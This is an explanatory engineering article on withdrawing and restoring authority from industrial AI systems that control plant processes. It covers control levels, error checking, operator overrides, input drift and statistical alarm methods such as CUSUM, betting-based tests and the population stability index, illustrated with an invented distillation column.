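# When to reduce an industrial AI system's authority: error rates, operator overrides and input drift as signals

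## Authority levels in industrial AI and the decision to withdraw them

An industrial AI system is software that learns from data and helps run a physical process, such as a refinery, a power station or a production line. Many only show predictions to the people in the control room. Others recommend changes, and a few change the plant's settings themselves. A system's authority level is how far it may act without a person. A plant can raise that level while the system performs well and lower it when performance declines. Withdrawal means reducing authority, partly or completely, for the whole system or for part of its work. Restoration means returning that authority afterwards.

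Plants and regulators can base a decision to withdraw an AI system's authority on three signals: its error rate, how often operators override it, and changes in its input data. How useful each signal is depends on where the AI is used in the plant and what else there would catch its mistakes.

### The layers of plant control

A plant runs on control loops. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the basic loop. A sensor measures a physical property such as temperature and sends the reading to a controller. The controller uses the reading and a target value, called the set point, to determine what command to send to an actuator, often a valve, which changes the process. The next reading shows the effect, and the cycle repeats. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

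Supervisory software sits above the basic controllers, collecting readings from many control loops and sending those loops new set points. Advanced process control, which is part of this layer, uses a model of the plant to adjust many settings together, for example to save energy while maintaining product quality. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, points out that such software keeps the plant within its constraints only while its model of the process remains valid. Operators monitor the process on screens, adjust set points and can take over by hand. They also handle conditions the software wasn't designed for, such as a faulty sensor, worn equipment or an unusual disturbance.

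The last layer is a separate safety system, with sensors, logic and valves that bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Engineers often keep it independent of the control system so that a control failure does not disable it, although some newer designs let the two systems exchange data.

An AI system that changes set points works in the supervisory layer, and the safety system does not assess how well it chooses them. A poor set point can waste steam or spoil product for weeks without bringing any pressure or temperature near a shutdown threshold. Shutting down the plant would often be a bad remedy because, as Alhazmi notes, it loses production and takes the plant through shutdown and startup, when process-safety incidents are concentrated. Withdrawing the AI's authority is a milder step because the plant usually keeps running while a fallback takes over.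 The fallback may be the conventional controller, a manual procedure or, if neither will do, a safe state.

### The control ladder

The distillation column in this example and all its figures are invented. The column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, and the lighter part rises as vapour and condenses at the top. The plant sends some of this condensed liquid, called reflux, back down the column to sharpen the separation. More steam and more reflux give a purer product at a higher cost. An AI system calculates new set points for both every five minutes, making 288 adjustments a day. Engineers later check 20 of these using laboratory analyses of the product.

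The AI on this column could hold any of five authority levels. Taken in order, they form the control ladder.

| Authority level | What the AI does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Reads the column's data and displays predictions or warnings | Runs the column and may use or ignore the display |
| 2. Recommend | Proposes steam and reflux settings | Decides whether to follow them and enters any change by hand |
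| 3. Act after approval | Prepares each change and carries it out once the operator accepts it | Approves, alters or rejects each change |
| 4. Act within limits under supervision | Changes the settings itself, inside a fixed range | Watches, can stop or replace any change, and takes over outside the range |
| 5. Act without routine supervision | Changes the settings itself, with nobody assigned to watch | Reviews the results later and responds to alarms |

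When the operator is busy, the AI's adjustment to the column goes ahead at level 4 but not at level 3. Moving the AI back from level 4 to level 3 also gives the operator more work, with 144 requests for approval in a twelve-hour shift, or one every five minutes.

Engineers in other fields have drawn up similar scales. At the first level of *IOGRUCloud* (2026), a greenhouse control platform, the software only issues alerts. At the second, it makes recommendations with confidence scores, and operators accept, dismiss or schedule them. For particle accelerators, *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community* (2026) defines a level at which the machine runs itself under predefined, stable conditions, and operators step in only when the goals or boundary conditions change. Authority on that scale depends on circumstances, and the same could hold for the column, with level 4 for the usual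 feed and level 2 for an unfamiliar one.

*Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) ranks AI agents by the tasks they can handle, from assisting a human operator up to coordinating several processes and finally "self-evolution". This scale measures capability rather than authority, and a very capable system may have permission only to make recommendations. A plant may also have good reason to withdraw authority from unchanged software if the equipment or raw material has changed.

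### Authority in steps: the case of advanced process control

Plants have gradually given software more authority before. *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, a newsletter post from IT/OT Insider, traces advanced process control through four phases. In the 1970s, engineers in petrochemical plants ran simulations on mainframe computers, which took hours, and treated the results as extra information. From the mid-1980s, faster computers ran alongside the control system and proposed changes live, such as raising a temperature by 5°C. Most operators overrode these proposals at first. In the 1990s, plants let the software change settings directly, within narrow bounds and on a limited part of the process. Since the 2000s, it has run around the clock on thousands of units, though operators can still override it. Some plants let it optimise overnight and review the results in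 the morning.

By this account, the progression took almost 30 years. A vendor of industrial AI sponsored the post, which cites no sources for its dates, so the order of the phases is more dependable than their timing. The phases correspond to levels 1, 2 and 4, and overnight running is close to level 5. The experience of the 1990s is the most relevant to withdrawing authority. Once the software was acting on the process by itself, engineers discovered that its models lost accuracy over time and needed continuous maintenance, so good performance when it received authority had not guaranteed good performance later.

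### Where industrial AI stands in 2026

Most industrial AI for which there is independent evidence sits at levels 1 and 2. In 2024 Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Havtil, reported that companies were using AI as decision support, with people still in charge (*AI and risk in Norway's petroleum industry*). A year later, in Havtil's *AI requires a holistic perspective*, its head of process integrity, Torleif Husebø, said the most common systems had an indirect effect on safety, often as decision support. Husebø also saw only a small step from AI that optimises drilling to AI with a safety-critical effect. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026) reports similar uses in industrial controllers generally, where AI mainly supports decisions or helps engineers program and commission equipment.

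At the German chemicals business Evonik Oxeno, AI models work at level 2. They recommend operating conditions for separating 1-butene by distillation, and operators review the recommendations before making any adjustment. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam consumption fell by 6% on average after the operators' dashboard came into use in late 2024. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but it indicates what a plant might lose by withdrawing authority unnecessarily. The company is now developing a way to transfer the results to its control systems automatically, which would take the AI beyond level 2.

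It is unclear from surveys how common each level is. In *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, a 2025 study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues collected 247 uses of AI and classed 21.0% as control of plant or equipment. That class includes autonomous vehicles, robots and drones. A third of all the uses were classed as "Other", and the survey respondents were self-selected, mostly recruited through LinkedIn. In the Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Survey* (2026), 66% of respondents used machine learning, but that figure covers everything from a warning light to a closed loop, in which software acts on the process with no person in between.

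A few plants have let AI control equipment in a closed loop. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, AI agents control a unit that removes acid gas. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that the supplier, Yokogawa, first trained the agents in a simulator, then introduced them one subsection at a time and left the plant's safety functions intact. The Emirati state news agency WAM reports in *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) that the petrochemical company Borouge completed a proof of concept for autonomous operation in a live plant. Ford (2026), in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, places that pilot furthest along the path from informing operators to running a closed loop. Ford writes for Honeywell, which took part in the project, and the performance figures for both plants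 come from the companies involved.

Researchers have given AI systems more authority in experiments than plants permit. Alhazmi placed language models above the basic controllers of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, and let them act within checked limits without human approval. Claude Sonnet-5 kept the plant within its hard constraints in all 39 runs, while the basic controllers alone failed in 15. A fixed table of rules also kept the plant within those constraints in every run, but it identified the underlying fault in only 2 of the 15 dangerous cases, while the model did so in all 15.

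With less computation for reasoning, the same model failed in one run. It mistook a disturbance in the feed composition for a sticking valve, and the plant tripped even though every action had passed the automatic checks. Limits on individual actions therefore do not remove the need to check whether the actions were right.

### Errors, overrides, drift and alarms

An error is an AI action or recommendation that a later check finds outside the agreed tolerance. Suppose the tolerance on the column is 2% and the AI set the steam to 10.3 tonnes an hour. If the laboratory result shows that the column needed 10.0, the adjustment was an error because it was 3% too high.

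A person overrides the AI by rejecting, changing, stopping or replacing what it proposed or did. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of AI actions or recommendations that people could have overridden. Twelve overrides in a full day at level 4 give a rate of 12/288, or about 4%. If the AI was off for half the day, the same twelve overrides give 12/144, or about 8%.

Input drift is a change in the data that the AI receives, compared with a reference period. It would occur, for example, if a new supplier's feed contained more of the heavy component. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer, and it can occur with or without input drift. If the trays inside the column corrode, the same feed needs more steam to reach the same purity, so the right steam setting changes even though the feed readings look normal.

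CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, use "model drift" to mean a loss of accuracy caused by data unlike the training data. Unfamiliar data do not always make a model less accurate, so a plant has to track changes in the input data separately from the model's accuracy.

The baseline is the period of accepted performance with which engineers compare later data, such as the column's first three months at level 4. A false alarm is one that sounds when performance has not worsened. Detection delay is the time between a real worsening and the alarm. If the trays fail on 1 March and the alarm sounds on 9 March, the delay is eight days, during which the AI makes 2,304 adjustments. For any one measure, a more sensitive alarm shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

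### From measurement to restoration

Suppose the column's trays have begun to corrode while the AI is working at level 4. The decision then runs through seven steps.

1. Engineers measure performance by checking 20 adjustments a day, while software counts the overrides and records the feed data.
2. They compare the results with the baseline. The checks used to find about one error a day, and over the past week they have found three.
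3. The weekly figure crosses a threshold that the plant fixed in advance, and an alarm goes to the shift supervisor.
4. The supervisor decides whether to withdraw authority, how far and for which part of the work. In this case the AI drops to level 2.
5. The conventional controller takes over the steam and reflux from their current settings, and the operator confirms that the column is steady.
6. Engineers review the case, find the corroded trays and retrain the model on data from the column as it now behaves.
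7. The plant restores authority in stages. It begins with shadow running, in which the AI computes adjustments that engineers record and compare but nobody carries out.

Where a delay would be dangerous, a plant can let the alarm trigger the handover directly and have the supervisor review the alarm afterwards. If the supervisor finds that it was false, there may be nothing to repair, and the plant can quickly restore the AI system's authority.

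### Why use three signals

Errors are the most direct evidence of how well the system is working, but engineers learn of them late. Each laboratory analysis takes time, 268 of the column's 288 daily adjustments go unchecked, and two or three errors in a day may be chance. Several days can therefore pass before the engineers have grounds to act.

An override is recorded as soon as the operator makes it, perhaps hours before any laboratory result, but it reflects the operator as well as the software. According to IT/OT Insider, early users of advanced process control overrode recommendations from models that were performing well. A low override rate may show only that nobody was looking, since Havtil warns that a supervisor's attention may wander once the work becomes routine. At level 5, no one is assigned to watch, so there may be hardly any overrides to count.

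Software can detect input drift as the data arrive, without a laboratory or an attentive operator. However, many such changes are harmless. Evonik built its models to follow changes in the feedstock, using more than a million pre-calculated simulations, so an alarm at every new feed would interrupt that work. Monitoring the feed would also miss the corroded trays, which change the right answer without changing the feed. A new supplier's feed would show up in the column's data within hours, but checks over the following days would be needed to establish whether the AI could handle it.

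## Measuring the error rate after deployment

To count errors, engineers need to know which settings the column should have had. No instrument displays this, so they work it out afterwards, mostly from laboratory analyses of the product. Some plants also have an online analyser, which takes and tests samples automatically. Quality results, such as a failed final inspection, can add evidence days or weeks later. If no measurement is conclusive, an engineer reviews the records and judges whether the setting was reasonable.

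### Where the right answer comes from

This evidence can be slow and inconsistent. *Practical Challenges In Developing Data-Driven Soft Sensors For Quality Prediction* (Liu, Srinivasan and SelvaGuru, 2008) describes a crude oil distillation unit at a Singapore refinery. The unit's analyser sampled the product about every half hour, and its readings lagged the process by about an hour. The laboratory was more accurate but tested only one or two samples a day, and its results took one to several hours to reach the plant's database. The two measurements sometimes differed by as much as 10°C on a property the refinery needed to know to within 3°C.

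Engineers have to compare each laboratory result with what the AI did when the operator took the sample. If the result of an 08:00 sample comes back at noon, an AI that makes an adjustment every five minutes has made 48 more by then. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) explains that operators commonly flip a switch to record the sampling time, so a late flip matches the result to the wrong moment. Operators also accept or reject each result. They may have good reason to reject one, but if they tend to reject surprising results, the measured error rate will be too low.

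One sample also reflects more than one adjustment. The Singapore unit took an hour or two to respond to a change, and the AI on our column makes 12 adjustments an hour. Engineers therefore need a model of the column to estimate from the product's purity which steam setting was needed. That estimate is uncertain, which matters most for adjustments close to the 2% tolerance. Engineers should count deviations in both directions because, as *An Algorithm for Soft Sensor Development for a Class of Processes* points out, making product that is better than its target uses excess energy.

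Laboratory measurements can also drift. Siang and colleagues note that the apparent error may fall sharply after someone recalibrates an instrument, even though the process has not changed. The same problem arises when one AI model grades another's work. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had a grading model rescore a fixed set of human-graded items at regular intervals. Since the items never changed, any lasting change in their scores had to come from the grader. The method correctly identified an unannounced change of grading model in all 60 runs. A laboratory can do the same by regularly analysing a reference sample of known composition.

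An error-based alarm can be useless when the correct answers arrive long after the predictions. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested such an alarm on a simulated mental-health classifier. When the answers were available immediately, the alarm sounded shortly after performance began to fall. When they were delayed by months to years, as is realistic in that field, it never sounded before the simulation ended. On the column, results arrive within hours, so the small number of checks is a greater obstacle than delay.

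### Choosing which actions to check

If engineers choose the day's 20 checks at random, the share of errors among them is a fair estimate of the share among all 288 adjustments. Checking only the adjustments that look suspicious is a good way to find faults, but it would overestimate the error rate because those adjustments are more likely to be wrong.

Suppose an AI system makes 288 adjustments a day and software flags 48 of them as unusual. If 5% of the flagged adjustments and 0.2% of the other 240 are errors, the overall error rate is 1%. Engineers who check only flagged adjustments will measure 5%. If the error rate among the unflagged ones then rises to 1.4%, the overall rate doubles to 2%, but the engineers still measure 5%. They can check flagged adjustments more often and still get an unbiased estimate of the overall rate if they also check a random sample of the others and weight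 each group's error rate by its share of the day's adjustments.

In Li's experiments, a cheap model scored every item and a more expensive one scored a sample. Rules that used the cheap model's scores to decide which items to sample either sampled almost everything or failed to respond, because the cheap model could not detect the decline they were meant to find. Li's own rule kept a minimum rate of random sampling and raised it as evidence of a decline accumulated. It detected clear declines at about a third of the cost of checking every item, but for the faintest declines it did no better than a fixed sampling rate.

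Averaging over all conditions can also hide a local problem. When quality fell on only one topic, Li's monitor missed the drop if it pooled all the topics but detected it if it tracked each topic separately. The equivalent on a column would be poor performance with one type of feed, and the Singapore refinery processed seven significantly different crude oils in one month. However, dividing 20 daily checks equally among four feeds leaves five for each, so evidence on any one feed builds up a quarter as fast.

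### What an override hides

Suppose the AI proposes 10.3 tonnes of steam an hour and the operator enters 10.0 instead. The next laboratory result shows the effect of 10.0, not 10.3, so engineers cannot check the AI's choice in the usual way.

Leaving overridden adjustments out of the error rate can make the AI look better than it is. Suppose engineers could check all 288 adjustments from a day when operators overrode 12. They find three errors among the 276 that went ahead, a rate of 1.1%. If six of the 12 overridden adjustments would also have been errors, the AI's true rate was 9/288, or 3.1%. If the operators later stopped intervening, the measured rate would rise from 1.1% to 3.1% without any change in the AI.

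The plant can at least calculate that the error rate was between 1.0%, if all 12 overridden adjustments would have been right, and 5.2%, if all of them would have been wrong. A model of the column can narrow this range by estimating the effect of each rejected setting, but engineers have to build it carefully. Siang and colleagues recall a distillation example in which more reflux went with lower purity in the plant's records, although more reflux raises purity, because operators and the controller had been adding reflux whenever purity was low. A model fitted to those records without any knowledge of distillation would get the effect of reflux backwards.

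### How many checks it takes

A run of error-free checks is weaker evidence of a low error rate than it may seem. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the exact bound is easy to compute for smaller samples. One error-free day on the column, with 20 checks, is compatible with an error rate of almost 14%. Bringing the bound down to 1% takes 300 error-free checks, or 15 days.

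The corroded-tray example started from about one error in every 20 checks. From here on, we assume instead that the column's error rate is normally 1% and that the plant wants to know if it rises to 2%. Even at 2%, two days in three will show no errors.

The number of checks needed depends on two risks. Suppose the plant accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which statisticians call 80% power. The standard formula for a one-sided test is:

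n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the old rate, p₁ is the new one, and 1.645 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. With rates of 1% and 2%, n is about 790. At 20 checks a day, that takes 40 days, during which the AI makes more than 11,000 adjustments. Detecting a jump to 5% takes only about 80 checks, or four days.

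Forty days is optimistic because the formula treats the old rate as known exactly. If engineers estimated that rate from a three-month baseline of 1,800 checks, they would need about 1,800 more to detect the rise, which would take another three months.

The formula also assumes that the checks are independent. Adjustments made five minutes apart share the same feed, weather and equipment, so if one is wrong, the next is more likely to be wrong too. If errors on the same day have a correlation of 0.1, each day's 20 checks are worth about seven independent ones, and the 40 days become 115. Spreading the checks over the day reduces the correlation, but a bad batch of feed can still affect all of them.

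### Control charts and the CUSUM

Few plants would want to wait 40 days to look at the results, so engineers can use a control chart to check them as they arrive. They plot each day's errors and draw a limit above the usual average, traditionally three standard deviations away. With limits both above and below the average, normally distributed measurements give one false alarm per 370 observations on average, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*.

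The column's errors are too rare for that figure to apply. At a 1% error rate, engineers expect 0.2 errors a day and the limit is about 1.5, so two errors in one day raise an alarm. At that rate, false alarms occur every 59 days on average. If the error rate rises to 2%, the alarm takes 17 days on average to sound.

A basic control chart treats each day separately, so it ignores a run of days that are all slightly worse than normal. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence instead. After each check, engineers update one number:

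S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

The number x_t is 1 if check t finds an error and 0 otherwise. The allowance k lies between the acceptable error rate and the rate to be detected, so here it can be 0.015, halfway between 1% and 2%. The sum starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it reaches a threshold, h.

With these values, an error adds 0.985 and a clean check subtracts 0.015. Suppose the sum is zero when the engineers find an error, which takes it to 0.985. Forty clean checks over the next two days bring it down to 0.385. Another error raises it to 1.37, and if no more follow, it returns to zero in about four and a half days. The sum never goes below zero, so a long period of good results cannot hide a later decline. The sum tends to rise when errors occur more often than once in 67 checks.

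The choice of h balances false alarms against detection delay. The figures below are averages for the column, assuming independent checks and a sum that starts at zero.

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms at 1% | Delay after a rise to 2% | Delay after a rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 120 days | 19 days | 4 to 5 days |
| 4 | about 300 days | 28 days | 6 days |
| 5 | about 700 days | 38 days | 7 days |

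Each step up in h more than doubles the time between false alarms and delays detection of a small rise by another nine or ten days. According to SAS, the statistics software company, h and k are usually chosen so that the average time to an alarm is long while the process is on target and short after a shift. The minimum acceptable time between false alarms depends on what false alarms and missed declines cost the plant.

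Simpler rules perform worse than a CUSUM on the column. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests a rule of thumb for retraining industrial models, which is to act when a measure exceeds its threshold for a set number of consecutive periods. If the column's alarm required three consecutive days with at least one error, it would give a false alarm about every 200 days and take 39 days to detect a rise in the error rate to 2%. A CUSUM with h = 4 gives fewer false alarms and detects the rise 11 days sooner.

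Engineers can get more information from each check by recording how far the setting was from the right one, instead of only whether it was outside the tolerance. The textbook *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example of a CUSUM chart for such measurements, with the allowance k at half a standard deviation and the alarm threshold h at five standard deviations. This chart raises a false alarm once every 465 samples on average. If the mean shifts by one standard deviation, it takes about 10 samples to raise the alarm, while the basic control chart takes about 44.

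After a repair, engineers may want the CUSUM to be more sensitive for a while. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* describes a "head start", in which the sum begins above zero. This makes little difference if the process is healthy, but if the repair has failed, the alarm comes sooner.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

The 790-check calculation was for one test at the end of 40 days. If engineers run an ordinary 5% test every morning and stop at the first significant result, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Fourteen independent tests would give a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. Daily tests on accumulating data overlap, so the risk grows more slowly, but it keeps growing. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) states that a test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone repeats it indefinitely, even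 when the model is stable.

Li applied a standard test at the 5% level to a rolling window of results, repeating it with every new observation. The test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Dividing the 5% among all the planned tests would control false alarms, but *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that this makes the tests much less sensitive.

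Anytime-valid methods solve the problem by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often engineers look. One way to build them is testing by betting. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, start with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bet on each new result that the error rate is above an acceptable limit, ε. After t checks the wealth is:

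M_t = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε))

Each z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and each λ is the size of a bet, chosen before the result is known. With a limit of 2% and λ fixed at 1.5, an error multiplies the wealth by 2.47 and a clean check multiplies it by 0.97. If the true rate is 2% or less, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the wealth is not expected to grow, and an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off. In general, the chance of a false alarm at 1/δ is at most δ. If the true rate is 5%, the wealth goes from 1 to 20 in about 184 checks, or nine days.

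Podkopaev and Ramdas compared the two approaches on 1,000 simulated streams with a constant average, following each for up to 1,000 observations. They allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%. The ordinary method soon exceeded that rate under continuous monitoring, while the betting method stayed within it.

Guaranteeing a limit on false alarms usually slows detection somewhat. When Timans and colleagues monitored a model on data from a naval gas turbine with a gradually decaying compressor, a plain running average raised false alarms. The betting method had the shortest delays among the methods with a guaranteed limit. A CUSUM can be faster, but its performance depends on knowing how the process behaves when healthy. Li set up a related method, the Page–Hinkley detector, using separate data that contained no change. It stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected a real change in the grading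 model only 8% of the time.

### Adding estimated answers to the real ones

The column's 268 unchecked adjustments also leave data, which software can use to estimate whether each adjustment was right. Many plants already have a soft sensor, a model that estimates product quality from readings such as temperature and flow. The soft sensor in Singapore differed from the laboratory results by 2.7°C on average, compared with 3.3°C for the online analyser. At another refinery, a soft sensor would have raised an alarm 130 minutes after butane went outside its specification, 270 minutes before the existing systems, according to *Soft-Sensor for Class Prediction of the Percentage of Pentanes in Butane*.

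A soft sensor can be biased, so engineers cannot treat its estimates as real checks. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a method that uses the real checks to correct the estimates. Suppose the soft sensor classifies 4% of the unchecked adjustments as errors. Among the checked adjustments, it classifies 3% as errors, but the laboratory finds 2%. The sensor therefore overestimates the error rate by one percentage point, and the corrected estimate for the unchecked adjustments is 3%. The correction is valid only if engineers chose the checked adjustments at random.

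The monitor tracks the running risk, which is the average error rate since deployment. It calculates an anytime-valid lower bound on this average and an upper bound on the baseline error rate. The alarm sounds when:

lower bound on running risk > upper bound on baseline risk + tolerance

The gap has to be larger than both the tolerance and the statistical uncertainty. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds. Podkopaev and Ramdas devised this rule for real answers only. Adding estimated answers reduces the uncertainty, so the lower bound can cross the threshold sooner.

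Zhang and colleagues used one real answer and 15 estimated ones at each step, close to the column's ratio of 20 to 268. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to an image classifier's inputs, and the true risk passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for the version that used only real answers. A method without real answers never raised it. In another experiment, they gave a language model harder questions from step 200 onwards. Its risk passed the limit at step 280, and the two monitors that used real answers raised the alarm at about steps 500 and 530.

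Estimated answers therefore saved 40 of 200 steps in the first case and 30 of 250 in the second. At one real answer per step, the saving on the column would be two days or less. The saving depends on the quality of the estimates. In the language-model test, the alarm came at step 450 on average when the best of five models supplied the estimates, and at step 509 when the weakest did. Estimates from a poor model can delay the alarm unless the monitor reduces their weight, which the adaptive version does automatically.

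These experiments covered images, language models and a simulated radio link, so it is still unknown how well the method would work with a plant's soft sensor. The experiments also allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, which is stricter than it sounds because it covers the system's whole life. By comparison, a CUSUM that averages one false alarm every 300 days is very likely to raise at least one within three years.

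### When a good record delays the alarm

The average error rate since deployment can respond too slowly to a sudden change to show promptly when to withdraw authority. Suppose the column runs for 12 months with an error rate of 1%, which then jumps to 5%. With a baseline of 1% and a tolerance of one percentage point, the running average has to pass 2% before it signals a problem. After four more months it is (12 × 1% + 4 × 5%)/16, which is exactly 2%. By then the AI has made about 1,700 errors since the jump, compared with about 350 at the old rate. The alarm would come even later, because it depends on the lower bound, which is below the average.

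The longer the system performs well before the error rate jumps, the longer the delay. If the jump had come after one month, the average would have reached 2% in ten days. More checks or better estimates would not remove this delay, because it would exist even if engineers knew every error. Zhang and colleagues use a sliding window of 60 steps only to decide how much weight to give the estimated answers. The running average still includes everything since deployment.

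An average over the last 30 days would pass 2% on the eighth day after the jump. But 30 days contain only 600 checks, too few to reliably detect a rise from 1% to 2%. Timans and colleagues also warn that shorter windows make false alarms more likely.

Betting on the current error rate does not by itself avoid the problem. With the fixed bets described above, a month at a 1% error rate would shrink the wealth to about three millionths, and returning to 1 would then take 39 days at 5%. Timans and colleagues avoid this loss by betting nothing while the average so far is below the limit. Without a window, though, that average includes the whole good record, so the bets would not resume for months. For the turbine, Timans and colleagues used a window of 50 steps.

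Restarting the test is another remedy. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising the alarm as soon as any of them does. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses such restarts to monitor models that assess loans. The newest tests don't include older data, so they can respond to a recent jump in errors. However, restarting changes the guarantee. A false alarm will eventually happen, but the average time before one is at least 1/δ steps. If engineers start a test each day and want an average of at least 300 days between false alarms, each test needs a δ of 1/300. Its wealth must then reach 300 instead of 20. At an error rate of 5%, that takes about 18 days instead of nine.

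The CUSUM restarts on its own, because its sum returns to zero after a long enough run of good results. With h = 4 it would detect the jump to 5% in about six days, whether the column had been running well for a month or a year. The running average is better suited to a yearly review, where a regulator may want to know whether the system's whole record has stayed within the agreed limit.

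## Detecting input drift and telling whether it matters

Hours before the laboratory results arrive, software can compare the column's temperatures, pressures and flows with the baseline. An alarm shows only that the data have changed, so engineers still have to find out why, and whether the AI's settings are worse as a result.

### Four causes of the same reading

Suppose a temperature near the bottom of the column has averaged 2°C above its baseline for a week. At least four things could cause this.

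| Cause | How it raises the reading | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Failing sensor | The sensor reads 2°C too high, while the column has not changed | Neighbouring temperatures and the pressure are normal, and a second sensor disagrees |
| Planned change | A new feed contains more of the heavy component, which boils at a higher temperature | The reading jumps when the feed changes, and other readings move with it |
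| Slow wear | Deposits on the trays (fouling) raise the pressure below them, so the liquid boils hotter | The reading creeps up over weeks and drops back after cleaning |
| Unfamiliar operating state | The plant runs the column at a much higher feed rate than in any of the AI's training data | The combination of flow, pressure and temperature is new |

A control loop can hide some evidence of drift. If a controller holds the temperature steady by opening the steam valve further, only the valve position drifts, so engineers should monitor valve positions as well as measurements.

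Standard detectors do not distinguish a failure from a change of product. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 readings from a simulator based on measurements from a real steel-rolling mill. The simulated mill rolled one main product and then three rare ones, and a bearing failed during one of the rare runs. Four common anomaly detectors, trained on the main product, flagged the rare products as well as the failure. A change detector found every change within 50 readings but could not tell which one was the failure.

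The researchers then retrained an anomaly model after each change and plotted how much each sensor contributed to its predictions. During the failure, the contributions of motor current and torque at the damaged rolling stand shifted clearly. An automatic test of these contributions also flagged the torque at two other stands, probably falsely, so an engineer still had to examine the plots, the raw signals and the repair history. The method does not yet handle gradual changes well, so it is least useful for slow wear.

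### Harmless drift and hidden harm

The same change in inputs can harm one model far more than another. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, studied soft sensors for a thickener, a tank in which solids settle out of mining waste, at a plant in Nanjing. They trained seven kinds of model on normal operation and tested them under changed conditions, apparently on a digital twin of the tank. When the load stayed unusually high or low, the inputs changed visibly. The average error of XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, rose by only a quarter, while that of support vector regression rose to about 60 times its normal level.

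Other scenarios, including a fault in dosing the chemical that makes the particles clump together and a drop in discharge efficiency, barely changed the inputs. In these scenarios, XGBoost's error rose to almost 500 times its normal level, and the other six models did about as badly. This is concept drift, because the same readings now corresponded to a different slurry concentration. The models received only the feed flow, two pressures and two indicators of the operating phase. A sensor on the chemical dosing line might have revealed the dosing fault.

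Many harmless alarms come from a poor baseline. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* advises collecting data that cover busy periods, quiet periods and the seasons. A three-month baseline that starts in January contains no summer, so warmer cooling water in July will look like drift. The AI can also change its own inputs. Timans and colleagues point out that a shift in the data may mean a model is successfully influencing the process. Engineers should collect the baseline at the AI's current authority level because the column will behave differently when operators choose the steam settings.

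### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) compares the spread of one sensor's readings with their spread in the baseline. Engineers divide the baseline into bins, often with an equal share of readings in each, and count how many new readings fall into each bin. With q for a bin's share in the baseline and p for its share now, the index is:

PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

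Suppose the plant divides its baseline measurements of feed composition into four equal bins, and the shares then become 40, 30, 20 and 10%.

| Bin | Baseline | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 × ln(1.6) = 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × ln(1.2) = 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln(0.8) = 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 × ln(0.4) = 0.137 |

The index for this feed totals about 0.23. By convention, an index below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding.

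The index ignores movement within a bin and changes in how two sensors vary together. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) notes that it becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one of the two periods, and that it cannot distinguish a real change in the population from an unstable measurement. On the column, a new feed and a faulty analyser can therefore give the same index value.

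### Where the cut-offs came from

The cut-offs come from banking. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to an example in a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis, who took no account of the number of borrowers or bins. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) found that people were using them without considering their rates of false alarms or missed changes.

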